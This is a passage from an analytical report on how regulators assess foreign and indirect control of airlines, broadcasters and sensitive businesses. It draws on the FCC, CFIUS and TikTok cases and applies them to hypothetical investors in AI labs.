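The approval left Virgin with some influence. Virgin would still hold $58.6 million of the airline's debt, and rival airlines argued that a company that relied so heavily on one backer could not be independent. The Department replied that it had generally not objected to a large loan if the lender had only basic protections. This is reasonable for money already lent, because a lender without vetoes has little to threaten the airline with until repayment is due. It's less convincing if the airline may need to borrow again, and Virgin had lent Virgin America more than $13 million in new money while the case was pending.

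Even the new American investment gave Virgin bargaining power over the investors. The airline could buy back the $10 million of new shares after six months, at a price that rose over time. Delta, one of the rivals, calculated that the investors would get nearly $15 million after six months or $30 million after two years. To prevent conflicts of interest, only directors with no interest in the shares could approve the purchase, which left the decision to the two directors Virgin had chosen. Virgin could therefore offer the investors a buy-back at a time that suited them in return for their support on something else. The U.S. Department of Transportation accepted the rivals' account of these terms, but only required the airline to report any buy-back.

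An airline has to remain a US citizen to keep its licence, so the Department reviewed Virgin America again after approving it. In January 2010 it found that US citizens still had actual control, according to CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010).

### Europe and Etihad

The European Union allows larger foreign stakes but has a similar two-part rule. Under a 2008 regulation, EU countries or their nationals must own more than half of an airline and effectively control it. Effective control means being able to exercise a "decisive influence" through rights, contracts or other means. Decisive influence is harder to establish than the American "substantial ability to influence", so a foreign investor can have more influence over a European airline than over an American one without breaking the rules.

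Etihad, the state-owned airline of Abu Dhabi, bought several stakes below the limit, including about 29 percent of Air Berlin, then Germany's second-largest airline, and 49 percent of Alitalia. It also bought most of Air Berlin's frequent-flyer programme and €300 million of the airline's convertible bonds. In 2014 the European Commission asked national authorities to check who controlled several airlines with large foreign shareholders, including Air Berlin. Neither Air Berlin nor Alitalia lost its licence over Etihad's stake.

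Air Berlin lost money for years and came to rely on Etihad's support. In August 2017 Etihad stopped funding it, and Air Berlin filed for insolvency within days. The authorities may have been right that Etihad did not have effective control, since declining to put more money into a company is different from running it. But Air Berlin's managers had good reason to keep Etihad happy while they needed its money, and they would have had the same reason if Etihad had owned 10 percent of the airline.

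### What the test costs and what it finds

Critics object that an actual control test is slow, unpredictable and easy for competitors to exploit. The airline cases support all three complaints.

DHL Airways told the Department about its new ownership in September 2000, and the case lasted until May 2004. The hearing took 14 days and produced more than 6,000 pages of testimony and written evidence. Virgin America waited 17 months for approval and could not sell tickets during that time.

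The results were also hard to predict. The Inspector General complained that no single public document listed the factors the Department used. Kolko based his view of Astar partly on the personalities of its owners, whom he called "a tough crew". Investors can't plan around a judge's opinion of their character. In the Virgin America case, US Airways argued for a strict reading of the 25 percent limit because Britain restricted American airlines' access to Heathrow, though those restrictions had no bearing on who ran Virgin America. Gjerset, in *Crippling United States Airlines*, called the regulators' interpretations archaic.

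The U.S. Department of Transportation (2006) tried to narrow the test. Its proposal would have let foreign investors direct an airline's commercial decisions as long as U.S. citizens controlled safety, security and military transport. The department withdrew the plan after opposition in Congress.

Competitors had an interest in the outcome. FedEx and UPS wanted to weaken DHL, and American, Continental, Delta and US Airways opposed a new low-fare airline. But they had the money and motivation to read hundreds of pages of contracts closely, and the Department adopted some of their points. It took away Virgin's sole power to choose and dismiss the trustee, its right to a seat on the pay committee and its royalties on flights without the Virgin name. By contrast, in the informal review of DHL Airways, competitors could not see confidential documents, and nobody had to swear that the airline's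 statements were true. A year after that review cleared the airline's ownership structure, the Inspector General still had serious questions about it.

The Virgin America case is the best evidence for the control test. A regulator that only counted shares would also have refused the first application, but because of the foreign investors in the hedge funds, who did not run the airline. Once the funds had excluded those investors, the regulator would have had to approve Virgin America with Virgin's vetoes, leases and licence terms intact. The evidence is limited, because the Department inferred control from contracts and the airline's history, and its public order gives no example of Virgin overruling the American directors.

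A numerical rule can also measure something other than shares. In 2003 Congress barred the military from hiring an airline that had earned at least half of its revenue over three years from a foreign company, if that company had voting rights in the airline or belonged to a foreign state. Astar passed the citizenship test but failed this one because it depended on DHL. The revenue rule is quick to apply and predictable, but it ignores guarantees like the ones that protected Astar. A regulator could use a revenue threshold to choose which companies to investigate, and then ask, as Kolko did, whether the dominant customer could make a believable threat.

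## Tracing influence through loans and service contracts: the broadcast rules

Airline regulators judge loans and contracts case by case, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio and television stations, has tried to set percentage thresholds for them. Under its rules, a lender, a programme supplier or a seller of advertising can count as an owner. Station groups then arranged their contracts so that those rules would not apply.

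Section 310(b) of the Communications Act limits foreign ownership of broadcast stations. Separate FCC rules limit how many stations one company may own, whatever its nationality, and set the percentages for loans and contracts.

### Section 310(b): a cap and a benchmark

Congress worried about foreign control of radio before commercial broadcasting existed. The law's wording goes back to hearings in 1912, as the FCC noted in a 2013 ruling. The law caps foreign ownership of the company that holds a licence at 20 percent, according to the FCC's summary. For a US parent of that company, 25 percent is a threshold for review, and the FCC may refuse a licence above that level only if it finds that refusal would serve the public interest. Most station groups can put a US parent above the licence holder, so the 25 percent figure usually matters more.

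For decades the FCC used this discretion freely for telephone companies but sparingly for broadcasters. Cooley's *FCC Approves Rules that Loosen Limits on Foreign Ownership of Broadcast Companies* (2016) notes that the FCC readily approved full foreign ownership of wireless carriers under the same statutory standard. The usual justification was that a broadcaster chooses what the public sees and hears, while a telephone company only carries calls.

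Staying within the ownership caps did not always protect a broadcaster. Rieman's *Foreign Ownership and Control of U.S. Broadcast Entities* describes a 1986 decision in which an FCC judge refused to renew the licences of a Spanish-language television network because foreigners controlled its stations, even though the foreign shareholding was within the legal limit on paper.

### Fox: foreign money and American votes

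The FCC had to decide whether to measure foreign ownership by votes or by money in the case of Rupert Murdoch's Fox stations. In 1985 Murdoch, who had just become a US citizen, told the FCC that he would control 76 percent of the voting stock in the company buying six stations. His Australian company, News Corp., would own the rest. Nobody discussed at the time that News Corp. had supplied 99 percent of the equity, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Fox TV violated federal law, may merit waiver, FCC finds*. The foreign share of the votes was therefore just under the 25 percent benchmark, while the foreign share of the equity was about four times the benchmark.

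According to a later FCC order, Murdoch had invested $760,000 at a fixed return of 12 percent, which comes to $91,200 a year however much the stations earned. That investment carried 76 percent of the votes. A News Corp. subsidiary held the other 24 percent and all the remaining equity. Anthropic's founders' share separates votes from money in a similar way.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, called the structure "a pure sham", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FCC to Let Murdoch Keep Fox TV Stations*. *Murdoch gains in US battle* (Cornwell, 1995) reported that the FCC decided unanimously in May 1995 that Fox had not deceived it. But the FCC counted the equity and concluded that the foreign stake was above 25 percent. It still let Fox keep the structure in July.

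Quello (1995), a commissioner who had also taken part in the 1985 decision, thought the source of the equity "immaterial" because Murdoch controlled the votes. His other reasons had little to do with control. He argued that Fox had relied in good faith on unclear precedents, that its investors deserved fair treatment, and that it had built a fourth national network to compete with the three established ones.

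Fox is a weak precedent for judging control by votes alone. Murdoch controlled both the American votes and, through News Corp., the foreign money, so the FCC did not have to ask whether a funder could put pressure on an independent voter. That harder question arises when a founder holds the votes and an unrelated company supplies the money.

### From 25 percent to case-by-case approval

In its 2013 ruling, the FCC told broadcasters that it would consider foreign stakes above 25 percent case by case. In 2016 it gave them the simpler procedure that telephone companies already used. A broadcaster's parent can now ask the FCC to approve total foreign ownership of up to 100 percent. It must seek specific approval for each foreign holder above 5 percent, or above 10 percent for certain institutional investors.

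A large investor cannot avoid this review by giving up votes, because the FCC can "deem" an investor with non-voting shares to hold votes in proportion to its equity. But *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes*, a law firm's summary of a January 2026 order, explains that holding even 50 percent of the votes in this way does not by itself amount to control, which the FCC considers separately.

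Paramount, which owns CBS and 28 television stations, used the procedure in 2026. It wants to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion including debt. Sovereign wealth funds from Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar have reportedly committed $24 billion. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists their expected stakes as 15.1, 12.8 and 10.6 percent, or 38.5 percent in total. *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) gives a total of nearly 50 percent, which may include other foreign investors.

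The funds would get only non-voting shares. The investment firm RedBird and the family of Paramount's chief executive, David Ellison, would hold all the votes. Paramount nevertheless asked for permission to be up to 100 percent foreign-owned, with each fund allowed to hold up to 20 percent.

FCC staff granted the request in September 2026. The official responsible accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would "not be able to wield any influence, let alone control" over its stations' decisions. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, replied that an investment of this size "secures influence over what gets said and made".

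The assurance goes too far, because the funds could still influence the Ellisons even though they have no votes and cannot outvote them. According to an FCC statement, Gomez had asked that the investment agreements be published. Any veto or consultation rights would probably appear in those agreements.

Paramount's better argument is that it has other sources of money. Ellison's father, Lawrence Ellison, has guaranteed the payments due under the merger agreement, and Grantham-Philips reports that the family and RedBird might have to pay more if the Gulf money fell through. A threat by the funds to withdraw would therefore matter less than it would to a company with no other backer. Judge Kolko reasoned similarly about DHL and Astar. If Paramount later needed new money, the funds would have more influence, as at Virgin America.

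The merger is on hold. Twelve states and the Writers Guild have sued to stop it on competition grounds, and a trial is due in March 2027. Connoisseur Media, a radio company, has made a similarly large request to Paramount's, asking the FCC to allow up to 100 percent foreign ownership, including voting rights (FCC, 2026).

### Deciding who counts as an owner

The FCC's domestic rules limit how many stations one company may own in a local market. Another domestic rule, which the FCC voted to repeal in 2026, limits the share of the national audience that a company's stations may reach. To apply any of these limits, the FCC must first decide whose interest in a station counts as ownership.

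Before 1999 it looked mainly at votes. A holder of 5 percent of the votes counted, while a lender or non-voting shareholder generally did not, even with an interest of more than 50 percent, as the FCC acknowledged that year. The FCC (1999) then adopted a test that adds equity and debt together, and began to count television programming agreements. It added television advertising agreements in 2014. These were the main tests in FCC's *Multiple ownership* (2015):

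| Interest in a station | Level at which it counts | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | 5% of the votes | None, but the level is 20% for some passive investors, such as insurers |
| Equity and debt combined | More than 33% of the station's total equity and debt | The holder also owns other media in the same market, or supplies more than 15% of the station's weekly programming |
| Programming agreement | More than 15% of weekly broadcast hours | The supplier also owns a station in the same market |
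| Advertising agreement | More than 15% of weekly advertising time | The seller also owns a station in the same market |

The test for equity and debt is the most original of these. The FCC's *Promoting Diversification of Ownership in the Broadcasting Services* (2010) divides everything the holder has put in, including non-voting shares and loans, by the sum of the station's equity and debt.

Suppose a station has $40 million of equity and $60 million of debt. A company that owns another station in the same city buys $5 million of non-voting shares and lends $30 million. Its interest is $35 million out of $100 million, or 35 percent, so it counts as an owner even though it has no votes.

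The further condition exempts ordinary lenders from the rule. A bank that lends the station $50 million mostly wants to be repaid with interest, while a rival station that lends the same amount may also want the borrower to compete less. A chip maker that lends to an AI lab is more like the rival than the bank, because it can profit from the lab's decisions as well as from the loan.

As the rule is worded, a guarantor does not hold debt, so the test misses loan guarantees. If a bank lends the $30 million and the rival guarantees the loan, the rival holds only its $5 million of shares, or 5 percent. But the station may have been unable to borrow without the guarantee, and it will need the rival again when the loan falls due.

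The 15 percent thresholds for contracts are low. If a station broadcasts around the clock, or 168 hours a week, a supplier reaches the threshold at about 25 hours a week, or three and a half hours a day. But a supplier with no other station in the market can fill the whole schedule without counting as an owner under this test.

The threshold for television advertising agreements was also short-lived. The FCC repealed it in 2017 and reinstated it after losing in court (FCC 2020). The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's decision in 2021, which restored the repeal. A ten-year contract that a station group signed in 2014 could have counted at first and then changed status three times before it expired.

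### Running a station without owning it

In broadcasting, a "sidecar" is a company that holds a station's licence while a larger group runs most of the station's operations. The larger group may produce the news, sell the advertising and handle the accounts. It may also guarantee the licence holder's bank loans and have an option to buy the station at a set price. The licence holder keeps voting control and legal responsibility.

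These contracts reinforce each other. A licence holder that wanted to drop its service provider would have to replace the newsroom, the sales staff and the loan guarantee at about the same time. An option to buy the station at a set price also weakens the licence holder's incentive to do so, because the option holder would get much of any increase in the station's value.

To decide whether the larger group has taken control, the FCC asks who really decides the station's programming, staffing and finances.

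Sinclair, one of the largest US station groups, has long had service contracts with Cunningham Broadcasting, formerly called Glencairn. In 2001 the FCC found that Sinclair had improperly controlled Glencairn and fined each company $40,000, a trivial sum for a large broadcaster.

The relationship came up again when Sinclair tried to buy Tribune Media, another station group. Sinclair had to give up some stations to stay within the ownership limits. It planned to sell WGN-TV in Chicago to Steven Fader, a business associate of its chairman, for $60 million, with an option to buy it back. Poynter (2018) reported that the FCC had doubts about the price. Another Chicago station had sold for $425 million in 2002, about seven times as much. A buyer who pays so little and may have to sell the station back seems to be holding it for the seller rather than owning it independently.

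In July 2018 the FCC sent the merger to a hearing to find out whether Sinclair was the real buyer. The deal collapsed the next month, so the FCC never ruled on the WGN sale. In 2020 Sinclair paid $48 million to settle three investigations, twice the previous record for a broadcaster, according to Multichannel News' *FCC Releases $48 Million Sinclair Consent Decree*. Only one of the three concerned what Sinclair had disclosed about the Tribune deal. Another, over programmes that did not identify their sponsors, accounted for $13 million. Losing the merger probably hurt Sinclair more than the penalty did, which suggests that a regulator has most power over hidden control when a company needs its approval.

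Nexstar, another large station group, was close to the 39 percent national audience limit. Buying WPIX in New York, the country's largest television market, would have put it over. Mission Broadcasting bought the station in 2020 with the FCC's approval, and Nexstar ran it under a programming agreement. Nexstar owned no station in New York, so the 15 percent line for programming did not apply.

In March 2024 the FCC concluded that Nexstar had taken control of WPIX in practice. Next TV's *FCC Orders Mission To Sell WPIX New York, Fines Nexstar $1.2 Million* reported that the FCC proposed penalties of more than $1.2 million for Nexstar and $612,395 for Mission, and told Mission to sell the station. The FCC had never before proposed a penalty for breaking the national limit, according to Communications Daily (2024). A month later it was considering Mission's proposed purchase of a second station,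 WADL, which Nexstar would have operated.

Both companies contested the findings. Nexstar argued that the FCC had seen the terms of the programming agreement when it approved the 2020 purchase, according to Communications Daily's *Nexstar* (2024). Nexstar also called the FCC's test unconstitutionally vague. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner and now the FCC's chairman, accepted that Nexstar "may be exercising too much control over WPIX" but worried about companies that had relied on earlier approvals, The Desk reported.

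Nexstar's complaint about the earlier approval is fair as far as the written terms go, because a company should be able to sign a contract that its regulator has read and accepted. But approval of the terms does not cover how the parties behave afterwards. Some of the FCC's evidence of that behaviour was thin. One example, described by The Desk, was a Nexstar logo at the end of WPIX's newscasts, which may show only who made the programme. Records showing whether Mission ever rejected Nexstar's advice would be much better evidence of who was in charge.

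### Did the contracts save weak stations?

Broadcasters defend service contracts as a way to keep weak stations on the air. Two stations in a small town may not earn enough to pay for separate newsrooms, sales teams and engineers. If one station does the work for both, the weaker one can keep broadcasting and may also carry local news it could not otherwise afford. A strict ownership rule meant to keep the weaker station independent could therefore force it to close.

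The argument is plausible for small markets, but it does not explain the terms of many contracts. The FCC's *2014 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* found that television advertising agreements often covered a large part of a station's advertising time, and that many covered all of it. In 2012 and 2013 alone, FCC staff reviewed 22 deals involving 31 stations with such agreements. A station can save money by sharing engineers and still sell its own advertising. Once another company sells all of it, the station has little independent income and little reason to compete with that company for advertisers.

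The figures do not show how many stations would have closed without help, which would require a comparison with similar stations that had no such contracts. The defence is weakest in the two best-known cases, WPIX and WGN-TV, since those stations are in New York and Chicago. Nexstar and Sinclair wanted them because they were valuable, but the ownership limits meant that someone else had to hold the licences.

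A regulator could allow the useful part of these contracts and forbid the rest. For example, it could let a struggling station share technical staff and a newsroom with another company, but not if that company also guarantees the station's loan, holds an option to buy the station cheaply and buys all its advertising time.

### The end of the national audience limit

The national limit started at 25 percent in 1985, and Congress had it raised to 35 percent in 1996 and 39 percent in 2004, according to the Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026). The limit was also looser than it sounded because the FCC counted only half of the homes that stations could reach on UHF channels, a frequency band that once gave poor reception.

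On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the limit and review large deals case by case. In its final rule, the FCC (2026) cited "seismic changes in the modern media marketplace" and argued that repeal would help local stations serve their communities. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court stops it (Gayed, 2026, *The FCC Killed the 39% Rule That Capped TV Station Owners*).

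The legal dispute is about who may change the limit. Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, argued that Congress set it in law and only Congress can change it. The cable associations behind the petition add that the 2004 law removed the FCC's power to alter or waive it. They have a commercial interest, because they pay station owners for the right to carry their channels and expect larger owners to charge more. The FCC (2026) replied that Congress had told it to change the rule at various times but had never withdrawn the agency's general authority over ownership limits.

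FCC staff had already waived the limit for Nexstar's $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another station group (Washington Examiner, *FCC removes TV broadcasters' market share cap*, 2026). In July, a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed appeals against that approval (Jacobson, *D.C. Appeals Court Sides With FCC, Dismisses Nexstar-TEGNA Approval Appeal*, 2026). The merger also faces an antitrust case led by 13 state attorneys general, and *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a November hearing on the injunction in that case.

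Unions and non-profit groups have asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in San Francisco, to suspend the repeal while they challenge it (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable and other pay-TV companies have filed similar challenges in Washington (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*). If the repeal survives, Nexstar could ask to own WPIX outright and would no longer need Mission there. The local limits would remain, so a group that wanted more stations in one city than they allow would still have a reason to run the extra stations under someone else's licence.

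## Screening foreign investors by the rights they receive: CFIUS

The FCC converts loans and contracts into percentages so it can count them as ownership. CFIUS looks instead at the rights a foreign investor receives, and for some businesses a single right is enough for it to review a stake of any size.

CFIUS is a committee of federal departments and agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary. President Ford created it in 1975, and since 1988 presidents have been able to block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. Filing is voluntary for most deals, but companies often file because clearance normally protects a deal permanently, while the committee can review an uncleared deal years after it closes. The committee can clear a deal, negotiate conditions, or refer it to the president, who alone can forbid it or order a sale. Few cases reach the president, because most investors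 withdraw or sell once they learn that the committee objects.

Until 2018, CFIUS could review only deals that might give a foreigner control. An investor who bought 8 percent of a start-up and sat in on its board meetings could learn how its technology worked without controlling the company. Officials worried that Chinese investors were doing this in Silicon Valley. In response, Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which let the committee review some stakes that fall short of control. The full rules took effect in February 2020.

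### Control

The committee first considers whether the investor could control the company. The eCFR's definition of control covers power "whether or not exercised", so the committee doesn't need to show that the investor has used it. The power can come from votes, board seats, contracts, informal agreements with other holders or "a special share".

The definition lists decisions that count as important, including closing research facilities, changing the budget, choosing new lines of business, ending major contracts, setting the rules for confidential technical information and dismissing senior managers. Releasing an AI model is not on the list, but the definition also covers "similarly important matters", and it would be hard to argue that releasing a lab's main product is less important than changing its budget.

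Some investor rights do not count as control by themselves. These include the power to stop a company from selling all its assets, filing for bankruptcy voluntarily or guaranteeing the majority owner's debts, and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. Such rights protect the value of an investment without letting the investor run the business.

Foreign holders who act together count as a group. In one of the regulation's examples, an American owns half of a company's votes and five unrelated foreigners own a tenth each. The five control the company if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block, but not otherwise. Under airline law, their stakes would count together in either case. The CFIUS approach is fairer to independent investors, but it requires someone to find the informal arrangement. The committee also considers whether several investors belong to the same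 foreign state, which matters when a government invests through more than one company.

### Three rights that fall short of control

The 2018 reform applies to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. According to FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a non-controlling foreign stake in such a business is a "covered investment", which the committee may review, if it brings any of these rights:

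- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate someone to it, or a board observer
- any involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

The rule sets no minimum percentage. It exempts certain investors from a few close allies, such as Britain and Australia.

In one of the control examples, a foreign investor with 13 percent of a company and one of its seven board seats does not have control, so before the reform the committee could not have reviewed the deal. If the company makes a critical technology, the committee can now review the deal because of the board seat.

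A frontier lab could fall under the rule because of its technology or the personal data it holds. "Critical technology" mostly means technology subject to US export controls, and those lists change, so a lab's models may be covered one year but not the next. The personal data test is more stable. A company generally qualifies if it holds certain kinds of identifiable data, such as health or financial details, on more than a million people, as a lab with a popular chatbot probably does.

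Which rights count depends on how the lab qualifies. The third right covers decisions about the "release of critical technologies". If a lab's models are critical technologies, a foreign investor's right to be consulted before a release is enough for CFIUS to review the investment. If the lab qualifies only through its users' data, that consultation right may not be enough, but the right to a board observer would be.

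### When the parties have to file

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two cases, normally at least 30 days before the deal closes. The first is when a state-backed investor acquires a quarter or more of the votes in a sensitive business. The second is when the business has critical technology that would need US authorisation for export to the investor. The second case has no minimum stake, so a small investment that comes with a board observer can require a filing.

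Under the first rule, an investor counts as state-backed if a single foreign state has at least 49 percent of its votes, but the way interests are counted makes this threshold easy to avoid. Suppose a state owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of the investor. The eCFR treats a parent as owning all of its subsidiary, so the state's interest in the investor is 75 percent. If the holding company owns only 49 percent, it is no longer a parent, and the state's interest is 75 percent of 49 percent, or 36.75 percent. Selling two percentage points of the investor therefore ends the duty to file under this rule, though the state has almost as much money at stake as before.

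The rule is even looser for investment funds run by a general partner, the firm that chooses and manages the investments. Only the state's interest in the general partner counts, so a state could supply 95 percent of a fund's money without having a "substantial interest" in the fund.

### Passive investors and investment funds

CFIUS exempts holdings of 10 percent or less from the control rules only if they are purely passive. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.223 Solely for the purpose of passive investment* (2011), an older edition of the definition, requires that the investor has no plan to exercise control, has no purpose other than passive investment, and does nothing inconsistent with that purpose. In its example, an investor fails the test by negotiating a right to appoint a director along with its shares.

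The regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, give an example of a passive investor whose open-market purchase of 7 percent of a company falls outside the rules for covered investments. The committee can't observe an investor's intentions directly, but it can examine the rights in the contract. A buyer who wanted only a return would have little reason to negotiate for the right to appoint directors.

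A separate exception covers foreigners who invest in an American fund as limited partners, even if they sit on the fund's advisory board. *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that the fund be managed exclusively by a general partner who is not foreign. The foreign investor must not control the fund's decisions, be able to unilaterally dismiss the general partner or set its pay, or have access to confidential technical information.

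The exception does not limit how much of the fund's money may come from one foreign investor. A general partner who raised most of the current fund from one foreign state, and hopes to raise the next fund there too, has a reason to consider what that state wants. The conditions prevent the state from controlling the fund, but they do not prevent this kind of influence.

### A 3 percent stake, with and without an observer

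Suppose Juniper, an invented sovereign wealth fund owned entirely by a foreign state, buys 3 percent of Larch, the lab from the earlier examples. Larch holds enough sensitive data to qualify, and some of its technology counts as critical.

| What Juniper gets with its 3 percent | Can CFIUS review the deal? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, held passively | No | No |
| Shares and a board observer | Yes, as a covered investment | Only if Larch's technology would need US authorisation for export to Juniper |
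| Shares and a veto over delaying a release | Yes, probably as control | Same as above |

Juniper pays the same price for the same shares in each row. The observer has no vote and may never speak, but would hear the board discuss unreleased models and read the board's papers about them. In a similar example in the regulations, a foreign investor who holds 4 percent of a technology company and has an observer on its board has made a covered investment.

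Juniper could not avoid review by buying the shares first and asking for the observer seat a year later, because the committee can also review a change in an existing investor's rights. If the committee objected only to the observer seat, it could let Juniper keep the shares on the condition that Juniper give up the seat.

Now suppose Juniper has no special rights, but Larch hopes to raise $10 billion from it next year. Larch's chief executive calls Juniper every month to keep it happy, and learns that it dislikes a planned delay. As long as he shares no technical secrets, the committee has nothing to review.

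### Forced sales

CFIUS seldom explains its decisions, so the public learns about most cases from company announcements and the press. Three forced sales show what the committee does when it objects to an investor.

Beijing Kunlun Tech, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 percent of the gay dating app Grindr in January 2016 and the rest two years later, without CFIUS clearance. Grindr held its users' locations and private messages, and in some cases their HIV status. CFIUS later objected, and Kunlun agreed in May 2019 to sell the app, which it did in March 2020 for about $600 million. A strict ownership cap would have prevented the purchase, whereas the forced sale came four years after Kunlun gained control and could not undo any access people in China had already had to the data.

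In 2017, the Chinese genomics company iCarbonX led an investment of more than $100 million in PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients compare treatments, and acquired a majority stake. The committee forced iCarbonX to sell, and the American insurer UnitedHealth bought PatientsLikeMe in June 2019. The committee did not need its new powers in this case because iCarbonX also held a majority.

Rain AI, a California start-up that designed AI chips, is closer to the case of a frontier lab. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, led a $25 million funding round there in 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also invested in Rain. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that the US government had made Prosperity7 sell its shares, which an American venture firm bought. The fund had to sell its whole stake even though it had invested a modest sum and came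 from a country friendly to the United States. The committee published no decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was worried about Prosperity7's rights in Rain, Saudi ties with China, or something else.

### Golden shares

The Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy US Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump allowed it in June 2025, after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the US government a "golden share", a single share with special powers and no claim on profits.

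Nippon owns all of US Steel's ordinary shares, but it needs the president's consent to move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production abroad, cut promised investment or close certain plants. The government can also appoint a director. In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after the Commerce Secretary warned that the government would use its veto, the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

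In this case, a holder with no ordinary shares can overrule a holder with 100 percent of them. CFIUS's definition of control mentions special shares, and under it a foreign state with the same powers would control the company.

A golden share could protect a lab's safety governance, for example by letting its holder veto any weakening of the published safety framework. But the holder could also use a broadly worded veto for other purposes. A government that is also a large customer might refuse consent to one decision to win a concession on another, such as whether to allow a use the lab would rather decline.

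*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested giving US sovereign funds 5 percent of the leading AI companies. An ordinary stake of that size would entitle the public to some of the profits but would not by itself let the government block anything. The government's influence would come mostly from its existing powers as a regulator and customer, although officials might regulate less strictly if public money depended on the companies' share prices.

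### TikTok: the 20 percent line

The dispute over TikTok began as a CFIUS case. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without clearance and merged it into TikTok. The committee later investigated, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. ByteDance did not sell, and by 2023 it was offering a plan called Project Texas. As Fortune (2026) describes it, the plan would have stored American users' data in the United States, set up an independent board and let officials examine the app's code.

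Congress wanted a clean break. A law of April 2024 prohibits app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless the president determines that a "qualified divestiture" has taken place. The sale has to meet two conditions:

- A foreign adversary no longer controls the app. A company is under such control if people or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea own at least 20 percent of it, or if it is subject to their direction.
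- The American business has no "operational relationship" with its former affiliates that remain under a foreign adversary's control. The law specifically rules out "any cooperation" on running the recommendation algorithm and any agreement to share data.

This is a better rule than a cap because ByteDance could not satisfy it just by transferring shares. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

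Ballou (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, a court filing for opponents of the eventual deal, counts five presidential extensions after the law's January 2025 deadline. The law allows only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only once binding sale agreements exist. Each order also told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, which carries penalties of up to $5,000 per American user, or up to $850 billion for 170 million users.

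The sale closed in January 2026. A new joint venture took over the American app, with the ownership split that DW reported:

| Holder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake, an American investment firm | 15% |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | 15% |
| Other new investors | 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the joint venture, just under the 20 percent limit for owners from countries on the list of adversaries. MGX doesn't count towards that limit because the United Arab Emirates is not on the list, but the two foreign companies together own 34.9 percent. ByteDance and the affiliates of its existing investors own exactly half. Those investors include American firms and do not take orders from ByteDance, but they benefit when the joint venture pays ByteDance more, so they may be less willing than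 an outsider to bargain hard with it.

### What ByteDance can still do

ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos people see, and licenses it to the joint venture. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the joint venture retrains the algorithm on American data and that Oracle checks compliance with the security terms. The joint venture also decides what content to remove, while TikTok's global business runs advertising and e-commerce, according to LexisNexis. Shou Chew, who heads the global business, has one of the joint venture's seven board seats. The joint venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, was Chew's "longtime right hand", according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok’s New CEO Brings Hollywood Connections, ByteDance Loyalty* (2026).

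The licence and the services matter more than the stake and the board seat. In CFIUS's example, a 13 percent stake and one of seven board seats do not amount to control, and raising the stake to 19.9 percent would probably not change that by itself.

ByteDance might use the algorithm to influence what Americans see. Retraining the algorithm changes what it has learned from users' behaviour, but would not necessarily remove an instruction written into the code, such as one to show fewer videos on a certain subject. Whether Oracle finds such an instruction would depend on how thoroughly it inspects the code, and on whether it inspects every update as well as the first version.

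ByteDance could also threaten to withdraw the licence. Under Judge Kolko's test in the Astar case, that threat would matter only if the joint venture believed it. Withdrawal seems unlikely because it would reduce the value of ByteDance's own 19.9 percent stake and the American revenue it still earns. A threat to delay improvements or charge more for the next version would be easier to believe, because carrying it out would hurt ByteDance much less. The joint venture could resist these threats if it had a permanent licence and enough engineers to develop the algorithm alone.

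Advertising and e-commerce bring in money and need information about users. If the joint venture wanted to remove a type of video that sold many products, the people responsible for sales would work for ByteDance. Ballou alleges that the two businesses still share software, AI models and staff, and that ByteDance employees receive aggregated data on American users. Some of this comes from a former employee with inside knowledge. But he lost his job in the separation, and the other two petitioners own shares in TikTok's competitors, so a court would need to test the claims.

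The arrangement does not appear to satisfy the ban on "any cooperation" over the algorithm, because ByteDance's subsidiaries manage how the American app works with TikTok elsewhere, which requires the two sides to keep working together. According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the president's September 2025 order, the joint venture controls the operation of the algorithms. The best defence of the deal is therefore that, once a licence has given the joint venture the right to use the software, it operates the software without ByteDance. That defence would be persuasive only if ByteDance supplied nothing beyond the licence.

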